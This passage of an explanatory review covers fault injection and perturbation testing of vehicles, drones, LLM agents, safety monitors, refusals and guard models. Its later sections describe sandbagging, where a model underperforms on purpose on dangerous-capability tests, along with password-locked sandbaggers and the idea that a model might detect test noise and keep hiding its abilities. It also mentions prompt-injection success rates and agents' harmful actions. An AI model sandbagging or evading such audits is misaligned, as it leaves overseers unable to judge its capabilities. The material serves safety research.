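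In one example, another car moved into the lane ahead and cut δ from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash. With the original 20-metre margin, the car would probably have had time to brake.

The search covered 41 kinds of fault at 2,400 moments in each of three Apollo drives, or about 295,000 possible faults. It selected 561, and 460 of these brought the car within a metre of an obstacle or out of its lane, while 5,000 random injections produced no hazards. The 460 hazardous faults all fell in 68 of the 7,200 moments, such as when the software first detected a pedestrian or when the car took a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow.

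That contrast exaggerates the advantage of the search. The 460 hazards are 0.16% of the possible faults, so 5,000 random draws from the same list should have found about eight. Many of the random tests used milder faults, such as GPU bit flips, or ran the other driving program. The search took four hours and simulating the selected faults took another 54, compared with an estimated 615 days to simulate every fault in a single drive. Like any search for the worst faults, it does not give a failure rate.

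### Plausible errors in perception

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered the information that a simulated car's perception software passed to its controller. They used only believable errors, such as a missing vehicle or a shifted position, and did not address where such errors come from. The car crossed a junction without traffic lights 18,356 times, 9,661 of them with an injected error.

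The errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision, and collisions rose from about 1% of runs to about 4%. Missing a vehicle was the most dangerous error, raising the odds 5.2 times. Detecting a vehicle that wasn't there raised them 2.2 times, and delayed information raised them 1.8 times. The controller timed its crossing to fit gaps in the traffic, so a phantom vehicle may have pushed it into a worse gap. The controller was deliberately simple, so these figures may not apply to a commercial car.

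Drones commonly compare each position reading from satellites with the position they expect from their own motion, and treat a large mismatch as a warning. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) describes a search for false positions that disrupt a simulated flight as much as possible while causing as little mismatch as possible. The false positions it found cut mission success from about 98% to 28–29% and raised the median collision rate from about 2% to at least 70%. A test that injected only large random errors would probably have made this check look much more effective.

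### Safeguards for vehicles and robots

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard that doesn't rely on the driving network to detect obstacles. A simple detector uses laser scans, and its designers can prove which obstacles it will detect, given their height and distance. If it detects one that the network has missed, it stops the car. An earlier version, Perception Simplex, also braked for obstacles beside the lane. The new version uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries and only eases off the throttle for obstacles in the next lane.

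The researchers injected the fault by recording the network's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. The network therefore could not detect the obstacle even a moment later, so the experiment tests a lasting fault. They ran each setting ten times.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|---|
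| Network alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both safeguards prevented every collision. But when the system missed an obstacle beside the lane, which was harmless, Perception Simplex still triggered an emergency stop in nine of ten runs. On a motorway, such a stop could itself be dangerous. In a separate simulator, the safeguard passed the obstacle's position to a route planner instead of always stopping the vehicle, and the vehicle finished 29 of 39 routes.

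Zero collisions in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, so the main evidence for this safeguard is the proof. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. The tests also assumed that the lane boundaries were correct. But one network supplied both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections, so a hardware fault could corrupt both at once, a case the researchers didn't test.

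Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, studied bit errors caused by low voltage in an agent that plays Minecraft. A language model plans subtasks such as mining logs, and a smaller network controls the individual actions, often hundreds per subtask. Both worked well with up to about one error per 10 million bits, but at higher rates the controller was much more robust than the planner. Xie and colleagues attribute this difference to the planner's very large activations and the normalisation that follows them. The controller may also be more robust because it makes a new decision at every step, while a bad subtask can last 600 steps before the planner reconsiders it.

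Their mitigation has three parts. A circuit removes abnormally large results, a rotation of the planner's weights evens out its activations, and the controller's voltage varies with what the agent is doing. Together these reduced the energy used for computation by 40.6% on average without lowering task quality. The researchers counted steps as well as successes because a faulty agent may still finish but take more steps, in which case lowering the voltage can increase the energy used per task.

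All these vehicles and robots were simulated. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a more realistic test bench for driving software, with real hardware in the loop. Testers can flip bits in CPU and GPU registers, delay sensor data or simulate misaligned sensors while the car drives through a scenario.

### A damaged language model as an agent

A language-model agent works in a similar loop, in which it calls a tool, such as an email program, reads the result and decides what to do next. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents behave when a fault has damaged the model. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped throughout, while the tools worked normally. As with the double flips tested on single answers, the results apply only where memory protection fails to correct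 or stop the error.

The 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them faulty, covered 218 tasks from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, the model must produce smart-home commands in a single reply. In AgentDojo, it uses tools over several turns and faces prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the data it reads. Agentic Misalignment tests whether it takes a harmful action when making consequential decisions. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, with Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B for comparison.

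Only AgentDojo let the agent correct an earlier mistake. Rubey and colleagues looked at two kinds of error in AgentDojo, malformed tool calls and endless repetition of a single token. They counted the agent as having recovered if it still completed the user's task.

| Model | Endless repetition | Recovered | Malformed tool calls | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
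| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Some agents noticed that an intended change hadn't happened and tried again. Others checked their tool call against the tool's specification and corrected the call. Agents could not recover from endless repetition because the output contained no action and AgentDojo ended the run. In practice, a program could detect the repetition, reload the weights and restart the task.

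The paper describes the malformed-call rates both as a share of runs and as a share of all tool calls. For Qwen3.8, the rate must be a share of tool calls. If 61.4% of its runs had contained a malformed call and 25.9% of those runs had succeeded, it could have completed at most 54.5% of its tasks, but it completed 57%. The paper also doesn't report how often malformed calls occurred without injected faults, so the faults may not have caused all of them.

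Faults also made the agents more expensive to run. Across the three benchmarks, Qwen3.6 produced 38% more output tokens with faults than without, and runs with endless repetition accounted for 96% of the increase. On HomeBench, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but output rose by 51.3%. On AgentDojo, output rose by 5.6%, partly because runs with endless repetition ended early.

Some faulty agents wrote fluently and made valid tool calls but still made mistakes. One misread a number, another changed a transaction without justification, and a third escalated a problem to the wrong place. Checking the output's format would miss all three errors. Rubey and colleagues give these only as examples, so their frequency is unknown.

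On average, faults barely changed how often prompt injections succeeded. The rate went from 32.7% to 32.5% for Qwen3.6, from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8 and from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite. But when the researchers replayed one random fault that had caused Qwen3.6 to obey a hostile instruction on all the AgentDojo tasks, the attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in the tasks set in the messaging program Slack. The share of user tasks completed went from 56% to 58%, so a test of ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem.

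The researchers chose this fault because it had caused a failure, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are. But an operator who checked only whether the damaged model still did its job would have kept it in service.

On Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% of runs for Qwen3.6, but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8 and from 5.6% to 4.5% for Granite. The percentages are consistent with about 90 faulty runs per model. If so, the 42.2% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the increase could be due to chance. Agents also vary from run to run without faults, and Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate this variation from the effects of faults.

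### Faulty tools and lost messages

A model that works correctly can also receive bad information from its tools. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools. The program could return errors, alter results, or delay or drop replies. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads about public tools. They did 1,350 runs with two models and three agent frameworks (the software that passes messages between model and tools).

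Another model scored the agents on task completion, and their average fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when there were faults. The model with 120 billion weights kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the one with 20 billion, though the uncertainty was wide enough that a modest difference either way is possible.

Retries could help little here because 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also distinguishes faults that a retry can overcome, such as a timeout or dropped connection, from those it can't, such as a suspended account. Users probably report permanent problems more often than temporary ones, so retries may well be more useful in practice than in this experiment.

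One framework usually responded to a failure by switching to another tool. The other two more often stopped using tools and answered with what they had. LangChain, one of those two, coped best, but it encountered an average of 2.3 faults per run, compared with 8.6 for the tool-switching framework, so the comparison doesn't settle which response is better. The judge can also overrate answers given without tools. In one faulty run, an agent did unit conversions from memory and scored 9.3 for task completion. Relying on memory may be fine for unit conversions, but not for a current price or a patient's latest test result.

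Agents handle obvious failures much better than plausible wrong results. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed outright, but only about 4.8 when it returned bad data. Ordinary recovery code has the same weakness, because a plausible wrong result raises no error. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) therefore proposes testing such results separately from timeouts and malformed data.

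Retrying a tool call can do damage if the call changes something. Suppose an agent issues a refund and the confirmation gets lost. Trying again may pay the customer twice, while assuming success may leave the customer unpaid. Xu (2026) tested a system with three protections against this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. The system logs each action before carrying it out, gives the action an identifier so that the receiving program can ignore repeats, and checks with that program after a crash.

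In 200 cases where a crash or a repeated request could duplicate an action, the full system duplicated none, while each of three simpler systems duplicated 117. Preventing duplicates is not enough for recovery, though. With the check after a crash switched off, the system still duplicated no actions, but in all 100 cases where the crash followed the action, it couldn't tell whether the action had happened.

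The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per unit of time as the least protected one. It also did not mark an action as complete without a record, so faults in writing the records left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. Zero duplicates in 200 cases would normally put the true rate below 1.5%, but the evidence is weaker here because the cases reused 96 model responses to 24 situations.

Whether a second agent helps depends on where it gets its information. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times while dropping, delaying or corrupting messages between them. About 21% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate warning, and the figure was 76% for messages that arrived with parts missing. In one example, an agent assigned to verify the work accepted a message that had lost some of the evidence.

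Teams with a flat structure completed 53% of their tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% for teams that worked in sequence or in a hierarchy. Nearly all of the advantage was in handling faults in the last handover, where one agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks or decides. In the flat teams, that agent could often get the evidence another way. For faults at earlier stages, the structures differed by less than one percentage point. Switching to a flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while switching to another language model rescued at most 4.5%.

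Zhou and colleagues also tested a mitigation that recovers missing evidence. It worked as long as at least one route to the evidence was unaffected, but failed when the same fault affected every route. A test that breaks one route at a time would miss this failure.

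## Perturbing inputs and weights to test safety training and monitors

Some safeguards are learned behaviours, such as a language model's refusal to help with a dangerous request, while others are separate models that monitor the main one. Both have to keep working when conditions change, for example when fog obscures a camera's view, a user describes an unusual situation or a company trains the model further on its own data. Testers imitate such changes by perturbing (deliberately altering) the inputs, activations or weights.

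Testers still compare each result with a clean run, as they do for bit flips, but the comparison is harder to interpret. A perturbation that weakens the safeguard may also weaken everything else the model does. Deciding whether a response is safe also takes judgement, and testers usually leave that to another model.

### Whether a monitor warns in time

A monitor for a neural network that processes camera images should raise an alarm when the network is about to make a mistake. To test one, engineers add blur, noise or fog to recorded images, or imitate a sensor fault such as a dead patch of pixels. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of altered photographs, has 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. Engineers then count how often the monitor raises an alarm before a mistake, misses a mistake or raises a false alarm. An alarm that comes too late for the system to act should count as a miss.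 Even a two-second delay matters in a car travelling at 20 metres per second, which covers 40 metres in that time.

These tests can flatter a monitor that merely detects bad weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer tests one on 1,000 video clips:

| | Clips | Clips with a mistake | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 500 | 20 | 2 | 48 |
| Heavy fog | 500 | 180 | 162 | 288 |
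| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 164 | 336 |

In light fog, the monitor raises an alarm in 10% of clips whether or not the network makes a mistake, and in heavy fog it does so in 90%. Its alarms therefore don't predict mistakes at either strength. Across all the clips, however, it raises an alarm in 82% of those with a mistake and 42% of those without one, which makes it seem to predict them. The engineer will notice the problem only by calculating the rates separately for each strength of corruption.

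The network also makes mistakes much more often on corrupted images than it does in service. If it errs in one ordinary clip in 1,000, and a monitor catches 82% of mistakes and raises false alarms in only 1% of the clips the network handles correctly, then only about one alarm in 13 will be correct. A monitor therefore also needs a long run on clean inputs to measure how often it would stop the car unnecessarily.

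Some sensor faults produce inputs that look normal, such as when a frozen camera keeps sending its last frame. A monitor can detect this by comparing successive frames, but not by judging each image separately. The false satellite positions that crashed simulated drones also looked normal, because they closely matched the drones' expected positions. A test that uses only visibly corrupted images would miss both problems.

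### Changed wording and changed situations

To test refusals, a tester can reword a dangerous request and see whether the model still refuses. But the model may also respond differently to the same wording. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four language models 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings each, combining five random seeds with four temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). For 18% to 28% of the prompts, a model refused under some settings and complied under others.

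That share depends on the number of tries. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, a single test has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, but 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. To isolate the effect of rewording, the tester has to run the original prompt as many times as the reworded one and compare the two compliance rates.

Another kind of test changes the situation so that the safe response changes too. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) took multiple-choice dilemmas in which a model has to pick an action and added an update to each that made the normally safe action harmful. For example, leaving a computer process alone may usually be the cautious choice, but it is the wrong one if the process is encrypting a company's files for ransom. This tests a model's choice of action rather than its refusals, but it addresses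 the same worry, that safety training may teach a model to give a fixed response instead of considering the consequences.

Their main measure, the brittle safety rate, is the share of dilemmas answered correctly before the update for which the model kept the same answer afterwards. Across 12 models and 351 dilemmas, the average was 32.4%, compared with 15.1% on ordinary commonsense questions altered in the same way. Every model had a higher rate on the safety dilemmas. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so Choi and Kwon also tested four models on 73 pairs matched for format and approximate length. The gap shrank to 11.9 percentage points.

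Normal accuracy predicted this weakness poorly. In dilemmas about sharing a limited resource, all 12 models chose the safe action more than 90% of the time before the update, but their brittle safety rates ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Choi and Kwon asked three of the models what would result from the action each model had stuck to. The models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of 320 cases. Some models objected to the action itself, and some distrusted the update.

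Distrusting an update isn't always a flaw, because a model that drops a safety rule whenever someone claims that circumstances have changed would be easy to manipulate. On seven of the models, the average brittle safety rate was 25.0% with the standard update, 22.5% when the instructions called the update verified, and 44.4% when they called it unverified. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 17.2% to 78.1% with the unverified label. The benchmark treats every update as true, so suspicion can only count against a model. A more useful test would mix true and false updates and count both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, like a monitor's false alarms and misses.

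Choi and Kwon also tested monitors on 24 situations that a software agent might face. Three monitors that received only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful actions. A control that also received the state of the system caught all 24 and raised no false alarms. The control was meant as an upper limit, so it shows that the extra information is enough to solve the problem, but not that a working monitor could obtain it. The other three monitors failed because the actions looked safe and only the situation made them dangerous. Tuning the threshold of such a monitor can't supply the missing information.

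### Noise in a model's activations

Perturbing a model's internal values tests whether safety training survives when the calculation is slightly wrong. Shahani and Scheutz did this in 2025 by adding Gaussian noise to the activations of language models. Gaussian noise consists of random numbers from a normal distribution, so each activation a becomes

a + σz,

where z is a fresh random number, usually between −2 and 2, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Harmful-output rates rose by up to 27%, and deeper safety training gave no extra protection. The second finding is the more useful one for developers, who might otherwise assume that more safety training also makes the behaviour sturdier.

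The 27% figure is the largest increase, not a typical one. It also comes from noise, which changes many activations slightly, whereas a bit flip changes one number, sometimes enormously. Because the two disturbances are so different, the effect of one can't be used to estimate the effect of the other. The double bit flips in agents, for instance, barely changed the average success of hostile instructions.

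The main difficulty is to tell damage to the safeguard from damage to the whole model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester measures refusals of harmful requests and correct answers to ordinary questions at two noise levels:

| | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95% | 80% |
| Weak noise | 75% | 78% |
| Strong noise | 50% | 15% |

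The weak noise is more worrying because it removes a fifth of the refusals and leaves the model capable. With strong noise, the model refuses even less often, but it can hardly answer anything, so many of its "harmful" answers may be nonsense. A tester who reported only the strongest noise would therefore learn the least about safety training, despite recording the largest drop in refusals.

The strength of the noise also has to suit the model. Noise with σ = 0.1 is a disturbance of about 10% if activations are typically around 1, but about 100% if they are typically around 0.1. Comparing two models at the same σ may therefore show only that one has smaller activations, so it is better to compare them at noise levels that reduce their ordinary performance equally.

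### Fine-tuning as a perturbation

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, though not at random. Several studies have found that models refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, even though the data usually have nothing to do with safety.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested 150 saved versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on harmless everyday instructions. Each version received 440 unsafe requests, and a third model classified each response as fulfilling or refusing the request. Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests fulfilled in every combination of model and data.

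As a control, they also had the Llama model answer the training questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The procedure was the same, but the answers contained little that was new to the model. Harmful responses increased much less than after training on human-written answers, and with one of the two datasets they fell at first. Most of the loss of safety therefore came from the new content or style of the human-written answers, not from the fine-tuning procedure.

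The size of the loss was much less certain than its direction. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. If one team tested a mitigation on the first version and another tested the second without it, the mitigation would seem to prevent about 40 harmful answers even if it did nothing.

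Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score of the Llama versions but made no clear difference to the Mistral versions. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one Llama version could have found the opposite. The seed is therefore a unit of sampling in these experiments, like the fault in an injection campaign. Testing one version on thousands of prompts measures that version precisely but gives little information about what the next fine-tuning run will produce.

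The score also gives equal weight to answers that differ in harm. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers that fulfilled requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning Mistral raised the average toxicity and its spread. Fine-tuning Llama increased the number of fulfilled requests but changed the average toxicity less, and one answer that counted as fulfilling a request was essentially harmless.

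In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent effect. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets, with four settings for each combination, and tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful prompts. Harmful responses generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data, then declined. By the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before, and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B became less safe on average, which agrees with the earlier study.

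The two studies used different judges, which may explain part of the disagreement. Fraser and colleagues counted responses that complied with the request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly used LlamaGuard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both judges to the same fine-tuned models, the scores did not match. A response that explains the dangers of a request without giving usable help fails if refusal is the only correct response, but not if the test is whether the response could cause harm.

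Some of the apparent loss of safety came from scoring errors. Two of the datasets required answers of a single letter or word. Models fine-tuned on them began to answer harmful prompts in the same way, and LlamaGuard labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though replying "C" to a request for help with a crime is harmless. For the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the average harmfulness score rose as its text became less coherent, so the judge was scoring incoherent text as harmful.

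Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing fine-tuning settings by how well the model does its intended task, and only then measuring safety. This makes comparisons between mitigations fairer, because a mitigation could otherwise look excellent just by stopping the model from learning anything.

### A guard model that stopped refusing

Guard models are classifiers that screen requests before another model sees them. Operators may fine-tune them too, to suit a particular field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tested the effects of fine-tuning by briefly training three guard models on ordinary instructions. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort its responses into refusals, compliance and an "ambiguous" group that fitted neither.

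| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Ambiguous before | Ambiguous after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| LlamaGuard | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

Granite Guardian's fall from 85% to 0% is too large to be chance, even with only 20 prompts. Every response became ambiguous, which Hossain and colleagues describe as incoherent and off-topic output, while the rate of compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0%. In the final layer they examined, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell to 0.00, which means the model barely distinguished them any more. The model seems to have broken down altogether rather than lost only its ability to recognize harmful requests.

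The LlamaGuard row shows that the keyword test suits these models poorly. LlamaGuard is built to label text, not to write polite refusals, so its original refusal rate of 5% is weak evidence of how well it worked. Its apparent improvement after fine-tuning is two more refusals out of 20 prompts. A direct test would check whether each guard still labels harmful requests as harmful and harmless ones as harmless, in a format the surrounding program can read.

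The danger of Granite Guardian's collapse depends on that program. If the program blocks every request without a valid label, the operator will notice at once that nothing gets through, as with a detected unrecoverable error. If it blocks only requests that the guard explicitly labels harmful, everything will pass without warning. An operator can check which happens by replacing the guard's output with meaningless text, without fine-tuning anything.

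Hossain and colleagues also propose a mitigation that, during fine-tuning, penalises changes in the internal patterns that separate harmful from harmless prompts. The penalties are heavier for the patterns rated most sensitive. With this mitigation, Granite Guardian's refusal rate after fine-tuning was 75% instead of 0%.

On a larger set of harmful prompts, with LlamaGuard as judge, the share of successful attacks on WildGuard was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% with the mitigation. This suggests the mitigation left WildGuard safer than it was originally, but on the keyword test its refusal rate recovered only to 20%, below the original 35%. Hossain and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate for harmless requests, and a guard that rejected everything would have had no successful attacks. The mitigation is promising, but these figures alone aren't enough for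 an operator to choose it.

### Noise as a detector

Noise can also reveal a model's hidden abilities. Developers test models for dangerous skills, such as hacking, and choose safeguards based on the results. If a model deliberately underperforms on these tests, a behavior called sandbagging, it could be deployed with too little protection.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed detecting sandbagging by adding Gaussian noise to a model's weights. Noise normally lowers a model's score. But a sandbagging model has both the ability and something that suppresses it, and noise may disrupt the suppression before it destroys the ability. If so, the score rises at moderate noise levels and falls again at high ones.

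The measure they use is the improvement ratio,

ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise.

If a model gets 30% of questions right without noise, and 36%, 45% and 20% at three increasing noise levels, ξ is 45/30, or 1.5. The controls, which are models not told or trained to underperform, tend to become less accurate as the noise grows. A classifier based on the models' responses to noise identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy.

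That accuracy would be less impressive if sandbagging were rare. Suppose the classifier is wrong 3.8% of the time for honest and sandbagging models alike, and 20 of 1,000 models are sandbagging. It would flag about 19 of the sandbagging models and about 37 honest ones, so about two in three flags would be false. It would still be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

Mistral Large is the most interesting case because it underperformed without being instructed to. Noise raised its score from 20 of 30 problems (66.6%) to all 30. If its chance of getting each problem right had stayed at two-thirds, it would have had about a 1 in 190,000 chance of a perfect score. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, even if the researchers tried many noise levels. With only 30 problems, though, the true error rate under noise could be as high as 10%.

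Luck is a bigger problem when the improvement is small, because ξ is calculated from the best noise level. Suppose an honest model gets 60% of questions right and noise has no effect on it. If a tester tries ten noise levels, with a different set of 100 questions for each, the best result will be about 67.5% on average, which gives a ratio of 1.13. Using the same questions each time reduces this bias but may not remove it. To find out what ratio is normal, testers have to run the same search on honest models, with as many noise levels and seeds.

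The ratio also depends on the starting score. A gain of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 2 when the score starts at 10%, but only 1.13 when it starts at 80%. A model that sandbags mildly will therefore have a low ratio even if the noise restores all of its ability.

### Whether the method held up

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later tried the method on harder cases. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed below their true ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

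The second team classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 hours with transcripts, prompts and probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations). With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. The team had not used noise, so the researchers tried that afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

Noise improved performance slightly more on tasks where a model was sandbagging, with an average improvement ratio of 1.094 compared with 1.038 on other tasks. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.018), but the standard deviations were 0.116 and 0.076, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If both follow a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the averages would flag about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and 36% of the others. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method was unreliable and could not separate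 sandbagging from ordinary underperformance. It also needed many repeated runs, which takes a lot of computation on long tasks.

Other research supports the worry about false alarms by showing that improvement under noise is not by itself a sign of sandbagging. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu's 2026 paper from the chip company Qualcomm, perturbs a model while it samples answers, to find out how uncertain the model is and so catch made-up statements. It reports that noise raised the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2B on school maths problems from 51.4% to 57.1%, and that of Phi-3-mini from 65.9% to 72.5%. Nobody suspects these models of hiding anything, yet their improvement ratios of 1.11 and 1.10 are slightly above the average for the Institute's sandbaggers. The numbers aren't strictly comparable with Tice and colleagues' ratio.

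The Institute reproduced the effect, but the detector failed its test. One possible reason is the choice of sandbaggers. Models that the Institute had only instructed to do badly typically had a ratio of about 2. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model's outputs, which left no obviously deliberate mistakes and may have tied the bad answers more closely to the rest of the network. The Institute also used a more restricted form of noise than Tice and colleagues, so its experiment did not exactly repeat theirs. It covered only two sandbaggers, both made from the same Llama model.

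Training worked better than noise. After training on a single correct answer from a test, both sandbaggers recovered their full performance on that test. But honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by ten percentage points, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It also overstated how much Oak was holding back. On a set of hacking problems, Oak improved by 36 points after this training but by only 13 when it received the password. This matters little to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the relevant one.

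### Artificial and natural flaws

As with planted software bugs, all these results depend on whether a flaw that researchers build in is as hard to find as one that arises naturally. Planted flaws could be easier or harder to find. In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an informal commentary on the Institute's study, Taylor and colleagues note that direct training may create unusually strong internal signals, which would make their sandbaggers too easy for probes to catch. Password-locked models may also be too easy to restore by training. On the other hand, these models didn't need to think about when to do badly. A model that chose to sandbag for its own reasons would probably have to work out when and how, and might reveal this in its written reasoning. The AI Security Institute also warns in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that password locking may not represent how real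 sandbagging would arise.

Noise roughly doubled the scores of models instructed to do badly, but hardly helped in the harder case of models trained to imitate a weaker model. Sandbagging that arises naturally could resemble either case. Mistral Large is the closest example of natural sandbagging here, and noise worked very well on it, but this is one model tested on 30 problems in a setting that researchers designed. The results on Cedar and Oak don't justify dismissing the method, but a model may still be sandbagging even if noise fails to improve its scores.

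A good next test would use a model that underperforms and also represents itself as doing so. Taylor and colleagues made one, called Willow, by training a model on instructions to do badly and then training away the obvious signs. It wasn't ready in time for the game, but they have since released it, so other researchers can try adding noise to it.

Anyone running such a test should also consider whether the model can detect the noise. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the activations for one sentence of a text, then asked models with 8 to 32 billion weights to identify that sentence. All the models did this easily, often without a mistake. A sandbagging model with the same ability could, in principle, keep giving wrong answers whenever it detected noise. The experiment doesn't show that any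 model would do this, since the researchers asked about the disturbance directly and applied it to activations, whereas Tice and colleagues' method changes the weights throughout the test.

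## What these tests can contribute to a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "hardware faults in the camera computer will cause fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of driving". The developer divides this into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as the results of an injection campaign. Linking the evidence to a claim requires assumptions. Suppose a mitigation neutralised 900 of 1,000 harmful injected faults. This supports a claim that it will neutralise about 90% of harmful faults on the road only if the injected faults resemble real ones and the car runs the version that the developer tested. A good safety case states these assumptions so that reviewers can challenge them.

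*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* contains a small example. It divides the claim that a classifier tolerates bit flips into claims about detection, mitigation and severity, and attaches an experiment on range restriction to each. For each type of fault, the chance of a loss is

chance of the fault × [(1 − detection) + (1 − mitigation)],

and the total risk is the sum of these chances, each multiplied by the severity of the loss. Adding the two gaps works well when both are small. If a check detects 99% of harmful faults and the repair neutralises 99% of those it detects, the formula gives 2% and the exact figure is 1.99%. If both are only 50%, the formula gives 100% and the exact figure is 75%, so the error is on the cautious side.

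The experiments give figures for detection, mitigation and severity, but Geissler and colleagues treat the frequency of faults as an unmeasured constant. They also assume that when the network produces infinite or invalid values, a second classifier or an emergency stop takes over, or there is time to repeat the calculation. Injecting more faults into the network can't confirm that the emergency stop works, so the emergency stop needs separate evidence.

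### What the standards and the law require

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Developers give each safety goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). *Methods to Optimize Functional Safety Assessment for Automotive Integrated Circuits* (Bağbaba, 2022) lists the targets for random hardware failures at each level.

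| Level | Failures per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 10^−6 | no target | no target |
| B | below 10^−7 | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | below 10^−7 | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | below 10^−8 | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's fault rate left after subtracting faults that directly cause a dangerous failure because either nothing protects against them or the protection misses them. The latent fault metric concerns faults that neither the protection nor the driver detects, and that become dangerous only when a second fault occurs.

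Both metrics depend on diagnostic coverage, the standard's term for the share of faults that a safety mechanism detects. Engineers can sometimes calculate it for a standard mechanism such as ECC, though Bağbaba warns that the calculated coverage may be accurate for the memory cells but not for the decoder that selects them. They cannot calculate it for a custom mechanism and have to use a technique such as fault injection instead. Range limits chosen for one network are presumably custom mechanisms.

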